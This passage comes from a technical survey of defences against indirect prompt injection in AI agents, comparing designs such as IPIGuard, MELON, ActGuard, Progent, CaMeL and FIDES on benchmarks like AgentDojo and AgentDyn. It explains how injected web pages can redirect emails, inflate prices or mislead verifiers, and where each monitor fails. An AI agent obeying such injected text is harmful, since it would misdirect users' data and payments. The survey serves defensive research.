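An and colleagues also try to protect calls already in the plan, since an attacker could change the recipient of an expected payment. If the model filling in the details tries to carry out an instruction found in a tool result, IPIGuard runs nothing and falsely reports that the action succeeded, so the model can return to the user's task. This relies on the model treating the injected instruction as a separate job, and they report that the defence occasionally fails.

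They tested each addition on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for the attack that worked best against the undefended agent.

| Set-up | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| Fixed plan | 52.6% | 42.1% | 3.2% |
| Fixed plan, extra reading allowed | 65.0% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Fixed plan, false confirmations | 51.6% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
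| Complete IPIGuard | 69.1% | 57.1% | 0.6% |

The fixed plan provided most of the security but lowered the agent's benign utility by about 15 points. Allowing extra reading restored nearly all of the lost utility.

An agent can leak private data even when it only reads, because a web address or a search query can carry that data. This is why Chrome restricts the addresses that its agent composes. An and colleagues therefore understate the risk when they argue that extra reading is safe even if an injection prompts it. They attribute the small rise in attack success to AgentDojo counting a visit to an attacker's website as a successful attack, although they say such a visit has no real-world impact.

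With GPT-4o-mini, IPIGuard cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 13.2% to 0.7%. It also stopped most attacks on the five other models tested. With GPT-4o as both planner and agent, 1.8% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 75.3% of tasks when there was no attack. IPIGuard's extra steps increased the time per task with GPT-4o-mini from 7 to 14 seconds and the input from about 6,200 to 14,600 tokens.

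Planning takes only about a fifth of the tokens, so a developer can use a stronger model for it without adding much to the cost. When o4-mini planned for GPT-4o-mini, the cost of the whole test rose from $6.73 to $7.99. Utility under attack rose from 57% to 64%, but benign utility fell from 69% to 65%.

### An unknown address and a changed figure

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can succeed against an agent with a fixed plan either by making the agent issue a call that isn't in the plan or by corrupting a value that the plan uses. Checking each call against the user's request alone is much better suited to stopping the first kind of attack than the second.

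Suppose the third supplier's page makes the office assistant send the comparison to an unknown address. The employee asked for an email to the manager, so a verifier can reject this call without reading the page. Chrome's Critic could veto it if the metadata includes the recipient. PlanGuard would detect that the address differs from the one on its list and refer the call to the judge. SIEVE's code would detect the same conflict and call the adjudicator. IPIGuard's graph would not include an extra email, and the recipient of the planned one would already be fixed.

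This assumes that the manager's address is in the request or a trusted address book. If the assistant has to find it in an old email, an attacker may be able to supply a false address, and the planner has no correct one to compare it with.

Now suppose the page makes the assistant report the first supplier's price as £5,200 instead of £4,200. The email still goes to the manager and compares three quotes. The employee's request contains no prices, so nothing in it conflicts with the false figure. PlanGuard's planner can't write the comparison before anyone has read the quotes, so the body of the email will differ from the plan even without an attack. The judge would then see the £5,200, but not the file containing the £4,200 quote. IPIGuard lets a model that has read the malicious page write the body, and doesn't check the finished text against the files.

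SIEVE has a better chance, because its adjudicator may be able to compare the email with the first supplier's file. But to do so, the adjudicator must read tool results, including text that could mislead it. It also couldn't detect a false price that the third supplier had put on its own page. If that price arrived in a named field of a database record, SIEVE's code would approve it without calling a model, because the code checks only that the value came from the expected field.

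Checks on payments have the same weakness. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, PlanGuard's planner can predict a payment but not its correct details. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to repay a friend for flowers. The agent looks up the price online, and an injection inflates it. A rule that checks only the recipient allows the payment, because the money still goes to the friend.

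Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each result, such as one that accepts only a number from the price column of a table. As with ParseData, a false number in that column would still pass the check.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

The main objection to these designs is that an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next. In one example from Xiang and colleagues, an agent plans to fetch sales figures from a billing service, but the service has replaced the function the agent needs, so the agent has to read the new documentation and change its plan. In another, a programmer asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent can't know which files to change until it has read the error messages, and each repair may reveal another error.

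A plan can include branches for problems the planner expects, but Xiang and colleagues point out that it can't list every possible error. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

AgentDojo rarely tests this difficulty. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan while working. They designed all 60 AgentDyn tasks to require it. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks with no defence, 8.3% with a defence that chooses the permitted tools at the start, and none with CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program. With DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve changes, it completed 30%.

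IPIGuard's effect on benign utility also differed between test sets. It barely changed benign utility on AgentDojo, but when Liang and colleagues ran it on AgentLure, benign utility fell from 100% to 42.5%. Its attack success rate there was 2.8%, the lowest of the defences they compared. Wang and colleagues found that plans for a whole task rarely matched what the agent went on to do, even without an attack.

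Chrome checks actions one at a time so that the planning model can change course. But the Critic must assess whether an unexpected step is reasonable without access to the page that prompted it. In the billing example, it would have to approve a switch to an unfamiliar function without access to the notice that the old one was no longer available.

PlanGuard is less flexible because its judge can accept unexpected arguments but never an unexpected tool. For future work, Gong and Deng propose using fixed rules to extract missing details. This might help when the missing detail is the amount of a bill, but not when the task's next step is unknown.

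IPIGuard, by An and colleagues, lets an agent make unplanned tool calls that only read data, but blocks unplanned calls that change anything. The paper argues that users should avoid asking an agent to act on whatever it reads, such as by telling it to pay the bills on a to-do list. Once a user has authorised the agent to follow outside content, an injected instruction looks like part of the task. The advice is sensible, but it rules out a lot of ordinary office work.

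SIEVE lets the adjudicator approve an unexpected call and then adds the call to the graph. This is how it can keep benign utility high on AgentLure, but its failures support An and colleagues' warning. Of 320 attacks on the DeepSeek V4 Pro agent, 19 succeeded. In each case, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. The adjudicator had no genuine version to compare with the replacement. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs outside evidence of what is authentic, and note that even the user might not recognise the false version.

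There is also evidence that the objection applies to fewer tasks than it may seem. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes a complete program before it opens the live website. The paper cites an earlier analysis of WebArena, a set of simulated web tasks, which found that a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks if each site offered a full set of trusted functions. The other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews, but not to choose new actions. None of the tasks required the agent to take instructions from what it read.

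Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An ordinary agent that could use both the browser and the sites' programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only the browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a security test for web agents, no attack took control of Baya, whereas 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary agents. If Baya's program fails, the model that wrote it receives a restricted error report with no website content and can try to repair the program. The model could therefore correct a misused function but not replace a missing one, which the billing example requires.

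To get these results, Chow and colleagues had to build and document a set of functions by hand for each website, and they leave automating this to future work. Baya also took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent that used the programming interfaces. Chow and colleagues did not try to protect the values that the program reads, so an attacker could still change a price.

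This approach would suit the office assistant's comparison of three quotes, because the employee has named the sources and the recipient. It would not suit an order that the assistant must place by following the supplier's instructions.

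## Tracing a suspect tool call to the text that caused it

When a task depends on what the office assistant reads, a verifier that sees only the employee's request can't easily tell a sensible change of plan from one caused by an injection. Several designs therefore let the verifier read what the agent read, so that it can try to determine whether the proposed tool call came from the employee's request or from the untrusted text.

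This gives the verifier more evidence but also exposes it to the attacker's text. Another difficulty is that untrusted text often legitimately influences a call. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to write to the third supplier, the address may have to come from the supplier's page.

### Checking each step against the user's goal

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed checking whether each step serves the user's goal, instead of whether it looks harmful. Task Shield uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message, including tool results. It treats the user's instructions as a list of goals. The model then rates how much every other instruction and every tool call contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, given the conversation so far. If the ratings add up to 0, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent a message identifying the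 step that did not serve the user's goals.

An email to the manager would get a high rating, and an email to a stranger should get 0. The rule is lenient because a total of 0.2 is enough for a call to run. Task Shield also adds a warning but leaves the suspicious text in the agent's input, so the agent may act on the text later.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. Utility rose from 50.1% to 69.8% under attack and from 69.1% to 73.2% without an attack. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.2% to 2.2%, and utility without an attack stayed at 68.0%. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used the same model for the agent and the shield. They acknowledge that the shield is vulnerable to adaptive attacks because it relies on a language model, and that a weaker model might do worse.

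AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, applies a similar test to the agent's reasoning. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, a language model checks the whole record of a run for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's objective. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a malicious review page. If the Prompt Guard 2 classifier misses the injection and the agent starts summarising the user's private chats instead of planning the trip, AlignmentCheck can still halt it before any data leaves.

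AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private test set and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At these rates, if one run in 1,000 were hijacked, only about one in 31 of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be real. The article also reports that LlamaFirewall cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that figure covers the whole system and doesn't isolate AlignmentCheck's contribution. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

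AlignmentCheck is also open to Gong and Deng's objection that a hijacked agent's reasoning is unreliable.

### Rerunning the agent without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests what caused a tool call by running the agent's model twice at each step. The original run has the user's request and the tool results, and the masked run keeps the tool results but replaces the request with a neutral prompt. If both runs propose similar tool calls, the request probably didn't cause the call, and MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

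Suppose the third supplier's page tells the assistant to email a stranger. The masked run will probably propose that email even though it has no request. It is unlikely to propose an email to the manager, because only the employee mentioned the manager.

MELON also stores the calls from earlier masked runs, because the original run may finish some of the user's work before it starts on the attacker's. It compares calls by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.8, and for emails it considers only the recipient. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete outputs instead of tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 1.0% to 17.3%.

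The results below are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In the last row, the original run also includes a second copy of the user's request, to keep the agent's attention on it.

| Set-up | Benign utility | Utility under strongest attack | Success rate of strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 54.1% | 51.0% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| MELON with repeated request | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |

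MELON alone has low utility under attack partly because it ends the run when it raises an alarm. It also raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as the items on an online to-do list. Like An and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as a security risk, but the tasks still went unfinished. Benign utility fell by 12 tasks, so the false alarms can't explain the whole loss.

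Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal was to influence what the agent told the user, for example to recommend an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover such attacks. It missed the other 18 because the two runs made different calls.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to an extension that averages the results of many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If harmless calls had an average similarity of 0.3, malicious ones 0.7 and the threshold were 0.5, the formula for 100 runs would limit the rates of false alarms and missed attacks to about one in 3,000 each. The formula assumes that the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. The 100 runs would also require 100 extra model calls per step.

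Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce MELON's results, so they compared their Sanitizer with MELON's published figures. The Sanitizer had more than twice MELON's utility under attack. Wang and colleagues object that a rerun can reveal a hijacking without showing which passage caused it. A developer needs to know that to remove the passage and let the agent continue.

### When legitimate data looks like an attack

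Two designs from early 2026 measure influence more selectively. *CausalArmor* (2026) acts only when the agent proposes a sensitive action. It removes the user's request and each untrusted passage in turn, much as RAGuard does with documents, and measures how much the action depends on each. It cleans a passage only if that passage influences the action more than the request does. *AttriGuard* (2026) also tests what caused the tool call rather than what a text contains. It reruns the agent with tool results modified to have less power to direct it, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same call.

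*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) questions the assumption behind such measures. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look it up. The tool result then strongly influences the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient.

One experiment tested a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure on 24 cases. In each case, the user authorised the same action with the same details, and the experiment changed only whether one detail came from the request or from a legitimate tool. The reconstructed measure rated the action as more suspicious in all 24 cases when the detail came from the tool, both when Llama calculated the scores and when Gemma did.

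The measure did respond to real attacks, rating unauthorised actions as more suspicious on average than authorised ones that relied on a tool. But moving a detail from the request to a tool changed the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm, the measure caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

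AttriGuard had a related problem. It blocked 36% of unauthorised calls and 47% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It automatically allows any call that exactly matches one in the rerun and sends most others to a further review. The review rejected 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones, but unauthorised calls were less likely to reach it.

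Those trials tested only the decision to allow or block a call. When Ahad and colleagues let an agent continue past that decision in 14 tasks, AttriGuard did better. With conflicting text in the agent's input, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of 13 blocked unauthorised calls, but it never did so after the nine blocked calls that the user had authorised. A false alarm can therefore make the whole task fail, even if the agent is free to try again.

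Another monitor, AgentWatcher, finds the passages that influenced a tool call and has a language model judge them by written rules. In a comparison on 200 inputs, it cut attack success from 16% to zero but also cut utility from 60% to 28%. Judging what the passages mean doesn't by itself solve the problem of false alarms.

### How ActGuard audits a tool call

ActGuard, by Wang and colleagues, uses influence only to choose which passages to examine. A verifier then decides whether they contain an injection.

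1. **Prediction.** When the agent proposes an action, it also names one to three tools that it may need next. It can still use a different tool.
2. **Comparison.** At the next step, ActGuard checks whether the proposed tool is among those predicted. It divides earlier tool results into passages of 80–180 characters and groups near-duplicates.
3. **Scoring, for an unexpected tool.** ActGuard finds the five passages most similar to the proposed call. It masks them one at a time and measures how the probability of the call's tool changes.
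4. **Argument tracing, for an expected tool.** ActGuard uses the call's arguments, such as a web address or a recipient, to search for the five passages they most likely came from. It sends these directly to the verifier.
5. **Verification.** The verifier, another language model, receives the user's request, the proposed call, the earlier tool results and the selected passages with their neighbours. It marks any selected or neighbouring passage that contains an injection.
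6. **Repair.** If the verifier marks nothing, the call runs. Otherwise, ActGuard replaces the marked passages with a short notice, and the agent generates a new action. ActGuard audits this one too, and allows at most two repairs per action.

The score for a passage s is

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) × ln[P(f) / P(f without s)] − (1/|g|) × ln[P(g) / P(g without s)]

Here f is the tool the agent proposes and g is the most probable predicted tool. P is the probability that a model would choose a tool given the user's request and the history. Dividing by |f| and |g|, the number of tokens in each name, keeps long names from distorting the comparison. A positive score means the passage favours the proposed tool over the expected one.

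As an invented example, suppose the assistant has read the third supplier's page and was expected to search next, but proposes to send an email. Masking one passage cuts the probability of "send email" from 0.60 to 0.06 and raises that of "search" from 0.20 to 0.70. If each name is one token long, the score is

ln(0.60/0.06) − ln(0.20/0.70) = 2.30 + 1.25 ≈ 3.56

The threshold is 0, so the passage goes to the verifier. A harmless passage with a much weaker effect would go too. If masking it lowered "send email" from 0.60 to 0.50 and "search" from 0.20 to 0.18, its score would be about 0.08. Wang and colleagues found that a higher threshold reduced the number of verifier calls but let more attacks through.

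Including the expected tool in the formula makes the score more sensitive. Without the expected tool, attack success in AgentDyn's daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 6.5%. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, calculates the probabilities in place of the agent's own model, so the score only approximates a passage's effect on the agent. Larger models were not consistently better among the five scoring models.

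An agent that has already read an injection may also predict the tool the attacker wants, which makes the malicious call look expected. Argument tracing still gives ActGuard a chance to catch such a call, and it also covers attacks that change only a recipient or an address. Argument tracing was the most important component in the tests, and removing it raised attack success in the daily-life tasks to 24.5%.

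### ActGuard's results and the limits of the comparison

Wang and colleagues compared ActGuard with defences that change the prompt, filter text or restrict actions. The table shows their GPT-4o-mini results for the defences whose figures on these tests this report has not yet given. Prompt Sandwich repeats the user's request after the tool results. Tool Filter selects the permitted tools at the start, and Progent applies permission rules to tool calls.

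| Defence | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Prompt Sandwich | 50.0% | 38.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| Tool Filter | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 62.9% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
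| Progent | 6.7% | 3.8% | 10.7% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 5.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% | 62.9% | 57.9% | 1.9% |
| ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% | 68.0% | 59.9% | 0.4% |

ActGuard's advantage is much larger on AgentDyn, whose tasks are harder to plan in advance. On AgentDojo, DRIFT comes close.

The advantage depends on the agent's model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ActGuard cut attack success on AgentDyn from 5.4% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.0% to 60.0%. That is a large loss when the undefended agent already resists most attacks. The other defences reduced task completion far more, and even with DRIFT, the best of them on this measure, the agent completed 33.9% of harmless tasks.

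With Gemini 2.5 Flash, benign utility rose from 5.0% without a defence to 26.7% with ActGuard. These tasks contained no injections, so removing injections can't explain the increase. ActGuard's prompt tells the agent to keep using tools until the task is complete, which may have helped. But benign utility was also 26.7% with Prompt Guard 2, which only removes text, so the undefended figure was probably unusually low. ActGuard's benefit to utility may therefore be smaller than the measured increase.

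Wang and colleagues did not test ActGuard against the closest alternatives, CausalArmor and AttriGuard. They say that official code was unavailable when they finalised their tests and that published results use different set-ups. Ahad and colleagues have since run AttriGuard, so comparing it with ActGuard should now be possible. Wang and colleagues also left PromptArmor and the Sanitizer out of their tests.

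### Predicting one step or the whole task

Wang and colleagues also compare ActGuard's step-by-step predictions with global plans, which set out the whole task in advance. Their table measures how often each kind of prediction matched the tools the agent used, not how many tasks the agent completed.

| Agent model | Step-wise match, no attack | Step-wise match, under attack | Global match, no attack | Global match, under attack |
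|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 61.1% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 54.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.2% | 69.6% | 16.1% | 0.0% |

The figures are not directly comparable because ActGuard predicts only the next tool and can name up to three, whereas a global planner has to predict the whole sequence. A planner that was right 65.9% of the time at each step, with independent errors, would get a whole five-step task right only about 12% of the time. Much of the gap could therefore come from scoring single steps in one case and whole sequences in the other.

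The fall to zero under attack is harder to explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted nearly 95% of the AgentDyn attacks without a defence, so injections should often have left its path unchanged. Wang and colleagues say only that global plans are sensitive to unexpected tool results and injected text.

The table supports the decision not to treat the predictions as a list of permitted tools. With GPT-4o-mini, about a third of the predictions failed even without an attack, so ActGuard would have stopped a great deal of legitimate work if it had blocked every unexpected tool.

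### When the verifier reads the attacker's text

A verifier that reads untrusted text can be misled by it, just as the agent can. Giving the verifier a narrower task may help, and ActGuard's instructions tell the verifier to treat the passages as material to check. But the verifier receives those instructions and the attacker's text in the same input, so keeping the two separate still depends on the model's behaviour.

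Wang and colleagues tested the weakness by adding text to the injections meant to make the verifier approve them. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, attack success was 2.1% without the added text and 1.6% with it. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 2.3% in both cases. This simple attempt to influence the verifier failed, but Wang and colleagues used one fixed wording, so the test does not show how the verifier would respond to an attacker who could observe its decisions and keep revising the text.

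Wang and colleagues also repeated the same injection many times in the tool results, to test whether the copies would overwhelm a search that returns only five passages. The attack did not succeed more often. But with many copies, the agent used so many attempts on audits and new actions that it failed to finish some tasks. They do not count this as a successful attack on availability because the attacker's action never ran, though an attacker who only wanted to stop the office assistant from comparing the quotes would have succeeded.

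The verifier's mistakes on harmless text also matter. Wang and colleagues measured its recall (the share of malicious passages it caught) and its precision (the share of marked passages that were malicious).

| Verifier | Recall | Precision | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5% | 69.0% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 87.5% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 85.4% | 42.7% | 2.3% |
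| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.6% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 2.5% |

Attacks succeeded least often with GPT-4o-mini, but it removed so much harmless text that the agent completed only half as many tasks as with GPT-5-mini. Even with GPT-5-mini, one in eight marked passages was harmless.

The verifier also has to let ordinary facts through so that the agent can do its work. One example in its instructions is an account number in a bill the user has asked to pay, which it should treat as harmless. ActGuard, like PlanGuard, can therefore miss a false account number.

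### The cost of an audit

Tracing a call takes extra computation. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though its two runs can happen in parallel. ActGuard needs a verifier call for most actions that follow a tool result. For an unexpected tool, it also needs up to 14 probability calculations: four to find the most likely expected tool and score the proposed one, and ten to rescore those two tools with each of five passages masked in turn. A repair adds another call to the agent and another audit.

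On AgentDyn, ActGuard increased token costs by about 26% and the average time per task from 54 to 106 seconds. DRIFT cost about the same as ActGuard but took 237 seconds, and CaMeL cost 59% more than ActGuard and took 212 seconds. Most of ActGuard's delay came from calculating the probabilities. Wang and colleagues report these measurements for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the utility and attack figures beside them are identical to those for GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear which model the measurements come from.

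Speed matters less when investigating an incident afterward. *AgentTracer* (2026) searches the log of a finished run for a path from an outside source to the suspicious action. In 100 AgentDyn logs without injections, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). It also flagged 25 steps that manual review found did depart from the user's request. An investigator would have had 38 flagged steps to examine, none caused by an attacker. To reduce such false leads, AgentTracer reports an injection only if it can connect the flagged steps to an outside source.

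## Fixed rules on tool use and on data leaving the agent

A verifier agent decides by reading text, so text written to mislead it might change its decision. A rule enforced by ordinary code doesn't have this weakness. If the rule says that the office assistant may email only the manager, the code compares the recipient's address with the manager's and blocks the call when they differ, whatever instructions the third supplier's page contains.

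Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, the idea dates from the 1970s. The monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In these designs, language models still propose the tool calls and often write the rules, but code makes the final decision, or at least sets limits that a model can't override.

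### Progent's rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a layer between an agent and its tools that checks each call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. For the supplier comparison, the list might be:

- allow reading a file, if it is one of the two saved quotes
- allow opening a web page, if it is on the third supplier's site
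- allow sending an email, if the only recipient is the manager

Progent gives rules that forbid a tool call priority over rules that allow it, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. It then returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can continue with the user's task.

Writing a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it from the request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads any untrusted text. The list may need to change later. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says, the first list can allow little more than opening the email. The model can propose new rules after reading the tool result, which may contain an injection.

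Progent limits this risk with a mathematical check. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules allow. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula holds for every possible value, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent adopts new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Otherwise, the change needs approval. For example, narrowing the permitted recipients from the whole company to the manager doesn't need approval, but adding a stranger's address does. An injection that fools the model therefore can't add permissions unless someone approves them.

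On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the solver didn't contribute to the results. Most of the protection came from the first list, which by itself reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

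No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make after the first list, though a busy employee might still approve a bad expansion.

Progent did much worse in Wang and colleagues' AgentDyn tests, where its rules left the agent able to complete very few tasks.

### CaMeL's tracked values

Progent's rules can restrict an argument's value but don't record where the value came from. If a rule lets the assistant email anyone at the company, an injection could choose the recipient. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps a record of each value's origin. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the original works:

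1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a price, a second model extracts it. This model can't give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that list its sources and who may read it.
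5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Splitting the work between two models protects the sequence of steps, but an attacker could still supply a false value for one of the steps. The tags let a policy restrict how such values are used. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the second model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays tagged as untrusted when the program uses it. A policy can then block anything from being sent to that address. For the supplier comparison, the policy could allow text from the web page in the body of the email but require the recipient to come from the employee's request.

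Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The loss of utility is much larger with weaker models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a published benign utility of 53.6% for CaMeL with GPT-4o, while their own undefended agent completed 83.0% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues found an even larger loss on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. These models evidently have difficulty writing a whole program in advance for data the planner can't read.

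*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that if each agent in a team runs its own copy of CaMeL, one agent can put a value from a tool result into its written instructions to another. If an attacker wrote that value, the second agent would treat it as a trusted request. The paper's extension, Multi-CaMeL, keeps such values out of the instructions and passes them separately, with their tags attached.

### FIDES's labels for integrity and secrecy

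Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent choose its next step as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. If the agent combines data x and y, the result is untrusted if either part is, and its permitted readers are

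R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose the employee, the manager and the finance team may read the first quote, and the employee, the manager and the legal team may read the second. Then only the employee and the manager may read an email that uses both quotes.

Code checks the labels against two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential tool call only if untrusted data did not influence it. The secrecy policy allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. This limits where a hijacked agent can send the data, but by itself it doesn't stop an injection from hijacking the agent.

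A developer can require a call to satisfy both policies or accept a call that satisfies either one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command line, explains that accepting either one lets a user deliberately send confidential data to an outsider, as long as an attacker couldn't have influenced the decision.

These policies soon stop an ordinary agent from continuing its task. Once the assistant has read the third supplier's page, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, including the email to the manager. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES and CaMeL both use a second model to keep untrusted text away from the planner. FIDES stores the page under a variable name, and the planner can ask an isolated model to summarise it, then send the summary without reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient while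 allowing an untrusted message body.

When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's reply to yes or no. A yes-or-no reply can't contain an instruction, although an attacker may still be able to make the answer wrong. Costa and colleagues left these restricted replies out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

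The table shows the share of harmless tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o.

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. Policies stopped every injection against both that agent and FIDES, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo's scoring had misclassified. The policies therefore provided the security, and FIDES let the agent complete more tasks under them. Its average benign utility was 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same policies and 84% for that agent without them. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage under the policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage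 points.

Some of the remaining loss is deliberate. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. One example is reading a bill in a file and paying it, which the policies usually prevent.

Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. Developers do not know in advance which fields attackers will use, so they might label some wrongly. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows only that the policies work when the labels are right.

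FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent opens one supplier's site if a confidential budget exceeds £10,000 and another's if it doesn't. The sites' owners could learn something about the budget even though neither URL contains a figure. Preventing all such leaks would mean largely forbidding publicly visible actions after the agent reads anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

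### ROPE's trusted origins

A fixed label can't reflect what the user has asked for in a particular task. An address in Alice's email might be irrelevant to one request and essential to another, such as "send the report to the address Alice gave me". Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the request determine which sources the agent may use, while keeping trusted origins separate from text that an attacker could have written. They accept three origins:

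- the user's request and account identity
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from Alice's verified address
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as an order number

Web pages and ordinary files don't qualify, even if the user names them, because an attacker may have written part of the text.

Every argument that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment, has a default rule for where its value may come from. A model called the router, which reads the request but no tool results, can adjust these rules for the task. Before any call that changes something or sends data out, code checks that each value matches one from a permitted origin. The whole value must match, so a name that appears only as part of a longer one doesn't count. The agent can otherwise call tools in any order.

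ROPE kept attack success to 0.2–0.3% across four agent models on AgentDyn. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of harmless tasks with ROPE, 46.7% without a defence and 18.3% with DRIFT. Ma and colleagues also tested how much the router contributed by replacing it with fixed policies.

| Permitted values | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
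| Those allowed by the default rules | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Those allowed by the router's rules | 36.7% | 0.3% |
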